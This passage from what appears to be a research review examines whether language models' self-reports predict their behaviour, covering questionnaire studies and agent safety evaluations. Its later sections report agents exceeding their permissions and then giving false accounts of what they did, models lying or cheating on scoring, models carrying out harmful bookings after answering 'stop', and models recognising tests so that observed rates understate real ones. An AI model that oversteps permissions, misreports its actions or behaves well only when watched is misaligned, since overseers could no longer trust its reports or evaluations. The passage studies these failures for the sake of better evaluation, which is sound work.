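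This is a weak correlation, like record B in the gym example. The study can't show a level gap, because agreeing with a statement and receiving a rating from a stranger are measured on different scales.

### How firm the result is

With only 25 models, the estimates for single tendencies are imprecise. Dividing the upper end of each interval by the ceiling gives a rough upper limit for the true correlation. This limit is about .21 for guardedness, so a strong relation is unlikely, but it is almost .70 for responsiveness and boldness, so a strong relation remains possible. The average is more informative, and its upper limit of .18 corresponds to a true correlation of roughly .28. Some of the models are related, which adds to the uncertainty. Contreras estimates that he would have needed about 50 models to detect a true correlation of .40 reliably.

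Much of the correlation for verbosity, the apparent exception, comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano. Its self-reported verbosity was 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and people's ratings of its verbosity were 1.8 below. Contreras's published standardised scores for each model give a correlation of about .35, slightly below his main figure, but only .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), but was a somewhat better predictor of how often it offered further help (.35).

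The correlations also depend on which messages are used. Contreras took 20 messages from an earlier pool and assigned four to each tendency, but his main analysis used the ratings from all 20 for each tendency. A model's guardedness rating therefore depends partly on how it answered a question about the Roman Empire, which gives it little reason to be guarded. When he used only the four messages meant for each tendency, the correlation for guardedness rose from −.14 to .35, but the one for responsiveness fell from .18 to −.42, and the average correlation was .01.

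These narrower results are based on six to nine ratings per model. For responsiveness, the reliability of those ratings was −.01, so there was practically no consistent variation to predict, and the correlation of −.42 is probably due to chance. The guardedness result is more interesting because better-matched messages should raise the correlation, but its interval still includes zero.

Two people who rated the same reply could end up in different halves of the split, so the reliability estimates partly reflect agreement about particular replies. The models' ranking would probably have changed more with 20 new messages. If the reliability of the responsiveness ratings across messages were .20 instead of .47, the corrected correlation would be .40 instead of .26. For deference and guardedness, however, a larger correction would only make the negative correlations more negative.

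### What the self-descriptions measured

A general tendency to agree or disagree with statements could also have produced the high alphas. For example, a model's responsiveness score rises if it disagrees with either of two roughly opposite statements. One is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and the other is that the model follows instructions exactly even when it thinks a different approach would work better.

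The scoring of the other groups has the same weakness. Disagreeing raises the score on every statement about responsiveness and deference, while agreeing raises it on every statement about guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scores therefore can't separate these tendencies from a general readiness to agree. Three of the ten correlations between the groups are sizeable, and all three have the sign that a readiness to agree would produce. The other seven are weak, so this readiness can't be the whole explanation. Contreras acknowledges that it may have inflated the alphas, though he found only small gaps between statements worded in opposite directions.

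This would be systematic error, which averaging 30 runs does not remove. If it made up half the variation in the scores and were unrelated to behaviour, a true correlation of .60 would appear as about .30 when the ratings had a reliability of .50. Most of the observed correlations were even lower.

The models' rankings on the direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios (average correlation −.07). Contreras used only the direct statements to predict behaviour, so the study does not show whether the scenarios would have predicted it better.

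In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras had forgotten to reverse-score the statements that were worded in the opposite direction from the rest of their group. For guardedness, the faulty scores correlated −.42 with the correct ones, and correcting them removed the positive correlation he had reported between guardedness and behaviour. His main conclusion still held after the correction.

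### Model judges as a criterion

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask language models to rate other models' replies. Contreras had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rate the 2,500 replies, leaving out those by models from the rater's own developer. Human and model ratings correlated at .51 on average, which is good evidence that the replies contained real differences for a questionnaire to predict.

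For responsiveness, though, the models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but .18 with people's. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against the judges would have found it fairly successful.

Contreras suspects that training has given judges and the models they rate a similar idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, a shared error that would inflate the correlation between them. Controlling for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks did not reduce the correlation, so any shared idea must concern something less obvious. But the difference between .53 and .18 was only just significant (p = .042) and was one of five possible comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

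The judges also gave great weight to length, with their verbosity ratings correlating .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Agreement among several such judges would not show that they are judging what people mean by verbosity.

### What other studies count as behaviour

Other researchers have compared models' answers with different kinds of behaviour. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, use the model's choice among four pieces of advice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) uses situational judgement tests, in which the model responds to a described situation. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) predicts how models behave when an automated system tries to make them do something harmful.

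The studies also differ in what they correlate. Contreras asked whether models that describe themselves as more cautious behave more cautiously than others. Some other studies ask whether the values a model ranks highest in a questionnaire are also the ones it favours elsewhere. A model's answers could reflect its own priorities correctly even if they didn't show how it compares with other models. For example, every model might put honesty above tradition in both its answers and its choices, even if the model that praises honesty most isn't the most honest.

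| Study | What the correlation compares | "Behaviour" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires* | Values or traits within each of 8 models | Probability of ready-made replies | .11 to .31 on average |
| Huang and colleagues | Ten values, using the average of ten models | Multiple-choice answer | .32 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 16 values within each model | Choice between two described actions | From below zero to about .7, depending on the method |
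| *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions* | 25 models on each of four traits | Response to a described situation | Often fails to predict the ranking |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 2,250 personas within each model | Generated social media posts | Persona changed the posts as expected |
| *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* | 28 models | Harmful behaviour under attack | At least .40 for three values |

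All these results compare how answers and behaviour rank models, values or personas. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* also reports stark inconsistencies between what models say about themselves and what they do, which may include level gaps. None of the other studies puts answers and behaviour on a common scale. A researcher could find a level gap by asking a model how often it refuses a certain kind of request and then counting its refusals.

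### Questionnaires and the probability of replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used 104 real queries that people had put to chatbots or to advice columns and forums. Each query came with five replies, and human raters had identified the values and personality traits each reply expressed. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was for a model. The model's score for a value was the average probability of the replies expressing it. The models did not have to write replies, so the scores measure what they would be inclined to write.

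Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of .74, and two personality questionnaires agreed at .77. The correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities were much lower, about .30 for values and .11 to .26 for traits. They also varied widely between models, from .64 to .90 for Qwen 2.5 72B and from −.80 to .34 for Gemma 3 27B. The trait figures are especially rough because each ranking contains only five traits, so swapping two neighbouring traits in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to .90.

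The problem may lie in the criterion, because the models' consistency within each value disappeared in the replies. The models may have had no general preference for, say, security across different queries, in which case no questionnaire could have predicted one. Alternatively, the probability of a reply may depend mainly on its length and phrasing, which could hide a preference. Adjusting for length did not close the gap between the questionnaires and the replies, but other features of the wording may still matter.

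People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they rated as similar to their own thinking, so the replies have some connection with what the questionnaires measure. However, these ratings are also self-reports, so people had an easier test than the models did.

### Declared and enacted values in models and people

Huang and colleagues gave the same two tasks to ten models and 47 Americans. The first was a standard questionnaire about ten values, including benevolence, security and power. For the second, the researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice and had two models write possible actions that each expressed one value. In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to introduce their son to his new girlfriend. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and suggesting a talk to clarify what the parents had agreed.

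The ten models' average questionnaire scores correlated .32 with how often they chose each value in the dilemmas, compared with .41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, but each correlation is based on only ten values. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval from about −.39 to .79 for the models and from −.30 to .83 for people. The study therefore cannot show that models are less consistent than people, or even that the relation between their answers and choices is weak.

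More strikingly, the models' average choices in the dilemmas correlated .99 with people's, and their average questionnaire scores correlated .91. If both groups depart from their declared values in the same way, the cause probably lies in the questions. An option that expresses power may be bad advice for a worried mother, whatever the respondent thinks of power in general. This problem of compatibility would affect any respondent.

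The models' choices in the dilemmas were also almost identical, correlating between .99 and 1.00 for every pair. As with LaPiere's hotels, there was almost no variation in behaviour for a questionnaire to predict.

### How the way of asking changes the correlation

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the options that researchers offer. They first asked models which of two values is more important in general, for every pair of 16 values. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas from the collection *AIRiskDilemmas*, each a choice between two described actions. Each action has labels for the values it expresses and, separately, for any risky behaviour it involves, such as deception (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026). A choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other.

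When models had to choose a side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied greatly from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the general questions and left those answers out of the ranking, but still forced a choice in the dilemmas. Correlations rose markedly across models, from about .2 to about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B. More capable models also tended to have higher correlations in this version (.58 across 16 models), whereas there had been no clear relation when both tasks forced a choice (−.20).

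This improvement would be expected if the neutral options filtered out non-attitudes. With only 16 values, the intervals for .2 and .7 overlap, so the general rise across models is better evidence than the Llama example.

When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisive choices for the ranking. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models' values guide their choices, but it does show that forced choices can make a model look more decisive than it is. Forced choices are still the more realistic test for a program that must approve or reject a payment, while neutral answers suit an assistant that can often ask the user what to do.

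The same researchers tried to close the gap by putting a model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly. The correlation did not reliably rise, and it fell for the Claude models. A strict order of 16 values is hard to apply to a complicated dilemma, and the model may have responded to the dilemma's details instead. Forgetting or misreporting its values can't explain the result, since the ranking was in the instructions.

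### Studies in which answers and behaviour agreed

Serapio-García and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with longer samples of their writing. They wrote 2,250 persona descriptions, each designed to set one personality trait at one of nine levels, for example from extremely introverted to extremely extraverted. For each persona, a model filled in the personality questionnaire and wrote up to 500 social media posts. Software then estimated personality from the posts. According to Contreras's summary, the generated text shifted as expected.

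This is good evidence that a persona carries over from a questionnaire to the model's writing, but weaker evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, because the instruction directly influences both measures. Suppose the instruction accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire scores and 50 per cent of the variation in the posts, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The scores and posts will correlate at √(.80 × .50) ≈ .63, even if the model's answers without a persona would not have predicted its posts at all. Using nine levels of a trait also creates far more variation than one would find between ordinary models, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

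The effect may also depend on whether the instruction names the trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* assigned models demographic personas, such as an older person or someone on the political left, rather than naming a trait. The questionnaire answers changed in roughly the same direction as real differences between such groups. The average match was .60 for the longer questionnaire and −.03 for the probabilities of replies, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means an identical pattern of changes.

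*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, which introduced AIRiskDilemmas, offers the best evidence that models' answers can predict a different kind of behaviour. It used 28 models' choices in the dilemmas to rank each model's values, then compared the rankings with published results from *HarmBench*, a test that uses automated attacks to try to make a model behave harmfully. Six values correlated significantly with the HarmBench scores. Models that gave more priority to privacy, respect and truthfulness were harder to lead into harmful behaviour, with correlations of at least .40.

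A correlation of .40 among 28 models has a 95 per cent interval from about .03 to .67. About one of the 16 values tested would be significant by chance, so six is more than chance would normally produce, though the values are not independent because they compete in the same ranking. A developer's general effort on safety may have influenced both results, but that would not weaken forecasts as long as it also applied to new models. The study predicted behaviour from the models' choices in concrete situations rather than from their descriptions of themselves, so it supports testing models with dilemmas more than asking them what they are like.

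### Why the self-descriptions failed to predict

Random error explains only a small part of Contreras's result. Thirty runs removed most of the sampling noise from the answers, and correcting for noise in the human ratings changed little. The improvement in Mahajan and colleagues' study suggests that random error has a larger effect when researchers force models to choose between values the models treat as equal.

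Poor compatibility between the questionnaire and the human ratings explains more. Only 6 of the 16 statements in Contreras's guardedness group are about declining or being wary of risky requests. Others are about, for instance, communicating in a functional rather than a personable way. But the human raters judged whether a reply held back from engaging with the request. Verbosity had the highest correlation with behaviour, and the statement that people rated for it is almost the same as one in the questionnaire.

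A closer match does not always solve the problem. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, the ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked, even though the situations came directly from the statements the models had rated. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares broad personality questions with specific ones based on the theory of planned behaviour. It also varies whether the model answers the questions in the same conversation as the behavioural task, because a model that can see its earlier answers may act consistently with them even if it has no tendency that lasts beyond the conversation. The paper describes the agreement between self-reports and behaviour as selective.

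The remaining explanation is that training teaches models how to describe themselves without making them behave that way. One sign of this is that models give socially desirable answers. Contreras cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which models' answers moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end of personality scales as the models answered more questions in a row. The effect was stronger in more capable models. In Contreras's own study, every model's self-ratings for deference averaged below 2 on the five-point scale.

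Such exaggeration weakens a correlation only if some models exaggerate more than others. Self-reported guardedness ranged from 2.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which does not fit well with Contreras's suggestion that models describe themselves as careful however cautious they are. The models gave stable and clearly different descriptions of their caution, but those differences did not match what people saw in their replies. Different developers may have trained their models to describe themselves differently.

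*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* provides more direct evidence about training. Models could usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item measured, but they could hardly ever do so for the ready-made replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to hide their purpose. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. With the rewritten personality items, the share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49 to 24 per cent. The effect on the value items was smaller and not statistically significant.

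They also compared four models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the original questionnaire, the targeted value explained 42 per cent of the variation in a model's answers before tuning and 61 per cent after. On the rewritten items, this share did not rise. With only four models, even a result shared by all of them gives p = .0625, but the pattern suggests that training strengthened the models' answers mainly when they could recognise what an item was about.

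Instruction tuning also changed the probabilities of replies, and did so similarly across the four models. But the values that gained in the replies differed from those that gained in the questionnaires. Scores for socially approved values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, while the corresponding scores for replies rose in seven and fell in five.

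## Forecasting a particular action from a model's answers

A safety evaluator often needs to forecast one kind of action rather than a general tendency. Suppose a company plans to use an *agent*, a language model that can operate tools such as a browser or a file system, to tidy its customer records. The agent is allowed to read every folder but to change files in only one. The evaluator wants to know how often it will exceed these permissions, for example by deleting a duplicate record in another folder.

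The table compares two questions she could ask, using Ajzen and Fishbein's four elements.

| Element | "Do you value honesty?" | "What would you do in this task, with these tools?" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Not specified | Delete the file or leave it |
| Target | Not specified | A duplicate in a read-only folder |
| Context | Not specified | The company's instructions and the agent's tools |
| Time | Not specified | During this task |

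A model could value honesty, delete the duplicate and openly report the deletion. The general question about honesty would therefore be a poor guide to whether the model deletes the duplicate, even if it answered truthfully.

An evaluator needs the system's log to check a forecast, because an agent's account of what it did may be false. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports on 1,081 unauthorised actions by open-weight models (models that anyone can download). In each case, the model had already read the decisive fact. When an agent asked for permission only after acting, its later report was false in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent otherwise.

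### Models predicting their own short answers

A specific question might still produce a good forecast if models know things about themselves that outsiders cannot see. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* with very small acts. For example, they asked a model to continue a list of animals, and in a separate conversation they asked it what the second letter of its answer would be.

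Without extra training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then *fine-tuned* them, or trained them further on chosen examples. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent after it was fine-tuned on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

Binder and colleagues also trained each model on examples of another model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent when Llama predicted GPT-4o. They concluded that the models had privileged access to their own tendencies.

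The advantage did not extend to behaviour that matters more for safety. Models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. When asked whether Llama would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

Later work also questioned what the advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither introspects. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged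 access as mixed.

### Predicting behaviour in nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much larger test on nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on a task's scoring and breaking the policy an agent works under. They measured how often each model showed the behaviour under different conditions and asked it to predict those rates. Their correlations therefore measure how well a model predicts which conditions make it more likely to misbehave, whereas Contreras's measure how well self-descriptions rank different models.

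| What the model sees | Correlation when predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 for the same question about AI agents in general |
| Its own record in other conditions | .19 | .28 for another model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 for the same question about AI agents in general |

More specific information improved the predictions, as the principle of compatibility suggests. But asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The average behaviour of the other models, which requires no questions, correlated .53 with the target model's behaviour.

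Random error does not explain the weak results. The models' predictions were consistent when repeated, and even with the exact questions, their correlation with the measured behaviour was typically only 27 per cent of the maximum possible given the noise in that measurement.

The average of other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (.35 against .24). Averaging may explain part of that difference. In a fairer comparison using single models, a model's answers correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour.

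Policy breaches by agents are the closest behaviour to exceeding permissions. In the two evaluations of these breaches, predictions based on the exact items correlated only .11 and .22 with behaviour. These evaluations also had some of the largest differences specific to individual models, so there were differences that a model's answers could have reflected. But the models were given only the opening of each task, and it is hard to predict how a long interaction will develop.

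Naming the model in the question made its answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rates about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Fine-tuning four models on their own records improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before training.

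### Agents that use tools

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, compared self-reports with what agents did when they could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. They observed 23 aspects of behaviour, including what an agent does when a user's requirements conflict. Fourteen models then picked the option that best described their typical behaviour. Each model's most frequent choice matched its most common behaviour in 50.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since always predicting the most common behaviour among all models might do better.

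The agents behaved consistently. Song and colleagues could match a model's profile from half the tasks to its profile from the other half about 90 per cent of the time. Erratic behaviour therefore cannot be the main reason for the mismatches.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to matching the question perfectly to the act. In one task, a user asks an agent to handle an email about booking a spa session for Mei. One page shows that the session uses a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each page is harmless alone, but confirming the booking would endanger her.

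The researchers showed models the pages from such tasks and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models that reasoned before answering chose "stop" for 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful tasks. When the same models did the tasks as agents, they carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harmful actions. They had answered "stop" for 81 to 89 per cent of the harmful actions they carried out.

The answers still contain some information. A hypothetical model with figures in these ranges might answer "stop" to 92 of 100 harmful tasks and carry out 50, including 44 of those 92. It would then act in 48 per cent of the cases where it answered "stop" and 75 per cent (6 of 8) of those where it answered "proceed". An evaluator who assumed the model would not act after answering "stop" would be wrong in almost half of those cases.

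Even this question did not fully match the act, because it presented all the relevant pages together and asked what *should* happen. An agent about to click "confirm" may have read the crucial fact several screens earlier. When Zhou and colleagues interrupted one model just before that click, it answered "stop" in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks if the fact was in the booking site's record, but in only 2 to 14 per cent if it was in the email.

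These results come from models made by Chinese developers. Five configurations of Claude and GPT models carried out at most 3.6 per cent of the harmful actions, but three of them also completed only 24 to 66 per cent of the harmless versions.

### Carrying a forecast from one setting to another

An evaluator may have good evidence about a model's behaviour in one setting but need to predict it in another. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such evidence transfers, using 3,200 scenarios that covered 20 patterns of behaviour, such as being organised or taking financial risks. In each scenario, a model chose between two reasonable courses of action. The model said what it would do itself in some scenarios, advised a user on everyday life or on a task in others, and carried out a task in the rest.

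Scores from conventional questionnaires differed from the models' choices by 22.7 percentage points on average. The gap was at least 40 points for a fifth of the model-behaviour pairs. It was largest, at 47.5 points, for rash behaviour when upset, where the models' answers often indicated more impulsiveness than their choices did.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the two scales differ. A model that rates itself 4 out of 5 for organisation scores 75 out of 100. If it then chooses the organised option every time, its choices score 100. That counts as a 25-point gap, although the answer and the choices do not conflict.

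The comparison between settings avoids this problem because it uses choices throughout. Within one setting, profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated .93, which implies a reliability of about .96 for the full set. But profiles from first-person decisions and from task execution correlated only .63. Correcting for unreliability raises that to about .65, so nearly all of the mismatch comes from real differences between the settings. Profiles from the two kinds of advice correlated more strongly, at .89.

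A forecast loses accuracy at each step from a model's answers to its actions. Suppose a questionnaire correlates .50 with a model's first-person choices, and those choices correlate .63 with its choices during tasks. If the questionnaire is related to task behaviour only through the first-person choices, its correlation with that behaviour will be .50 × .63 ≈ .32.

The rates also changed across the four settings, with an average gap of 23.4 points between the highest and lowest rates for a given model and behaviour. A company that needs to know how often an agent will overstep its permissions therefore cannot assume that the rate will match how often the model recommends doing so to a user. It could test several models in both settings and adjust for the usual difference, provided that new models shift in the same way. Liu and colleagues' figures should not serve as that adjustment, because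 they studied only nine fairly old open-weight models, with ready-made options.

### Acts that occur once in a thousand cases

Models may exceed their permissions only rarely, and then even a good forecast could give mostly false warnings. Suppose it happens in 1 of 1,000 cases, and a warning based on the model's answers catches 80 per cent of those cases but also flags 10 per cent of the rest. That false-alarm rate is realistic, since the reasoning models in Zhou and colleagues' study answered "stop" to 9 to 15 per cent of harmless tasks.

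In 100,000 cases, the agent will exceed its permissions 100 times, and the warning will catch 80 of these. It will also flag 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 80 of the 10,070 warnings, or 0.8 per cent, will be right.

The table shows how the same warning performs when the act is more common.

| How often the act occurs | Share of warnings that are right | Correlation between warning and act |
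|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | .70 |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | .56 |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | .23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | .07 |

The warning separates harmful from harmless cases equally well in every row. The correlation of .07 is low because the behaviour hardly varies, as with LaPiere's hotels. An evaluator who tests a warning on a set in which half the cases are harmful will greatly overestimate how often its alarms will be right in use, where harmful cases are much rarer.

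Repeating the question helps if the false alarms are random. If the evaluator asks three times and acts only when she gets three independent warnings, she will catch 51 per cent of the acts, but the false-alarm rate will fall to 0.1 per cent and a third of the warnings she acts on will be right. Repetition will not help if the model gives false alarms on the same harmless cases every time.

Observing a rare act directly takes many runs. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its permissions on each run, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is .999ⁿ. That is about 90 per cent for 100 runs and 5 per cent for about 3,000. A clean record over 3,000 runs would suggest a rate below about 1 in 1,000, but at that rate an agent that handles a million tasks would still exceed its permissions about 1,000 times.

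The runs must also cover different situations. If the agent always oversteps in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the others, running 100 situations 30 times each is no more likely to reveal the problem than running each once.

Counts of rare acts are also an unreliable criterion for comparing models. Suppose models exceed their permissions in 1 of 1,000 runs on average, and the standard deviation of their true rates is half that. With 1,000 runs per model, the expected number of violations has a variance of .25 between models, while chance adds a variance of about 1, so the reliability of the counts is only .20. With 10,000 runs, it rises to .71. A study with too few runs could find almost no correlation between answers and violations even if the answers were excellent predictors.

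### Models that recognise a test

More runs will not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give .50, and the models scored between .76 and .89. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

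These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Their records of real use come from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic. Counting how often models mention a test unprompted gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation.

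It is less certain how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that altered models' awareness of being tested and shifted their safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions. In another study, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

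Recognising a test can distort a model's answers and its observed behaviour in the same way. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 5 per cent of tasks it believes are real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the evaluator will observe a rate of 1 per cent. If the agent also gives reassuring answers when it recognises a questionnaire, it may predict a rate of about 1 per cent. The forecast will then appear accurate, but the rate in real use will be 5 per cent.

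This shared error can create a correlation across models. Models that are best at recognising tests may give the safest answers and behave most safely under observation, even if they are no safer in real use.

An evaluator can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by varying how much the same task looks like one. If the rate of violations rises as the task becomes more realistic, she should not rely on the rate from the obvious test. If the rate stays the same, she has some reason to trust it, though the model may still recognise the most realistic version as a test. Logs from monitored real use would be a better check, because they record the behaviour she wants to forecast.

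### What answers can add to behavioural tests

A model's answers can help an evaluator decide which cases to test. In the example above, the warning was wrong more than 99 per cent of the time, but the cases it flagged were about eight times as likely as average to involve a violation. If she tested only flagged cases, she would need about 375 independent runs, instead of 3,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation. She would still need a random sample of the other cases to estimate the overall rate and to find violations that the warning misses.

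Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest asking models to compare situations rather than state their own rates. When models had only a description, their choices of the riskier of two situations correlated .22 with behaviour, compared with .04 for their stated rates. Asking what AI agents in general would do also removes much of the flattering bias. If a model admits that it would exceed its permissions, the admission is worth testing, but a denial is weak evidence if nearly every model denies it.

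A model's answers can also help explain why it failed. Without reasoning, models in Zhou and colleagues' study answered "stop" to 62 to 73 per cent of harmful tasks but also to 38 to 44 per cent of harmless ones, so they were poor at recognising danger. With reasoning, they usually recognised it but often acted anyway, a problem that better recognition alone would not solve. Asking one model, just before the final click, whether to proceed reduced harmful confirmations by 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it.

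When an evaluator can safely reproduce a situation, she can test what the model does in it instead of asking what it would do. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided under different circumstances. Its solution was to let the model give the altered case to a fresh copy of itself, which makes an actual decision instead of predicting one.

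An evaluator who already has behavioural data should check whether a model's answers improve the forecast at all. Blandfort and Pawar found that direct self-reports added nothing detectable once they accounted for the average behaviour of other models (a correlation of .04, with an interval that included zero). Predictions based on the exact test questions added a little (.12), though some of that may come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.
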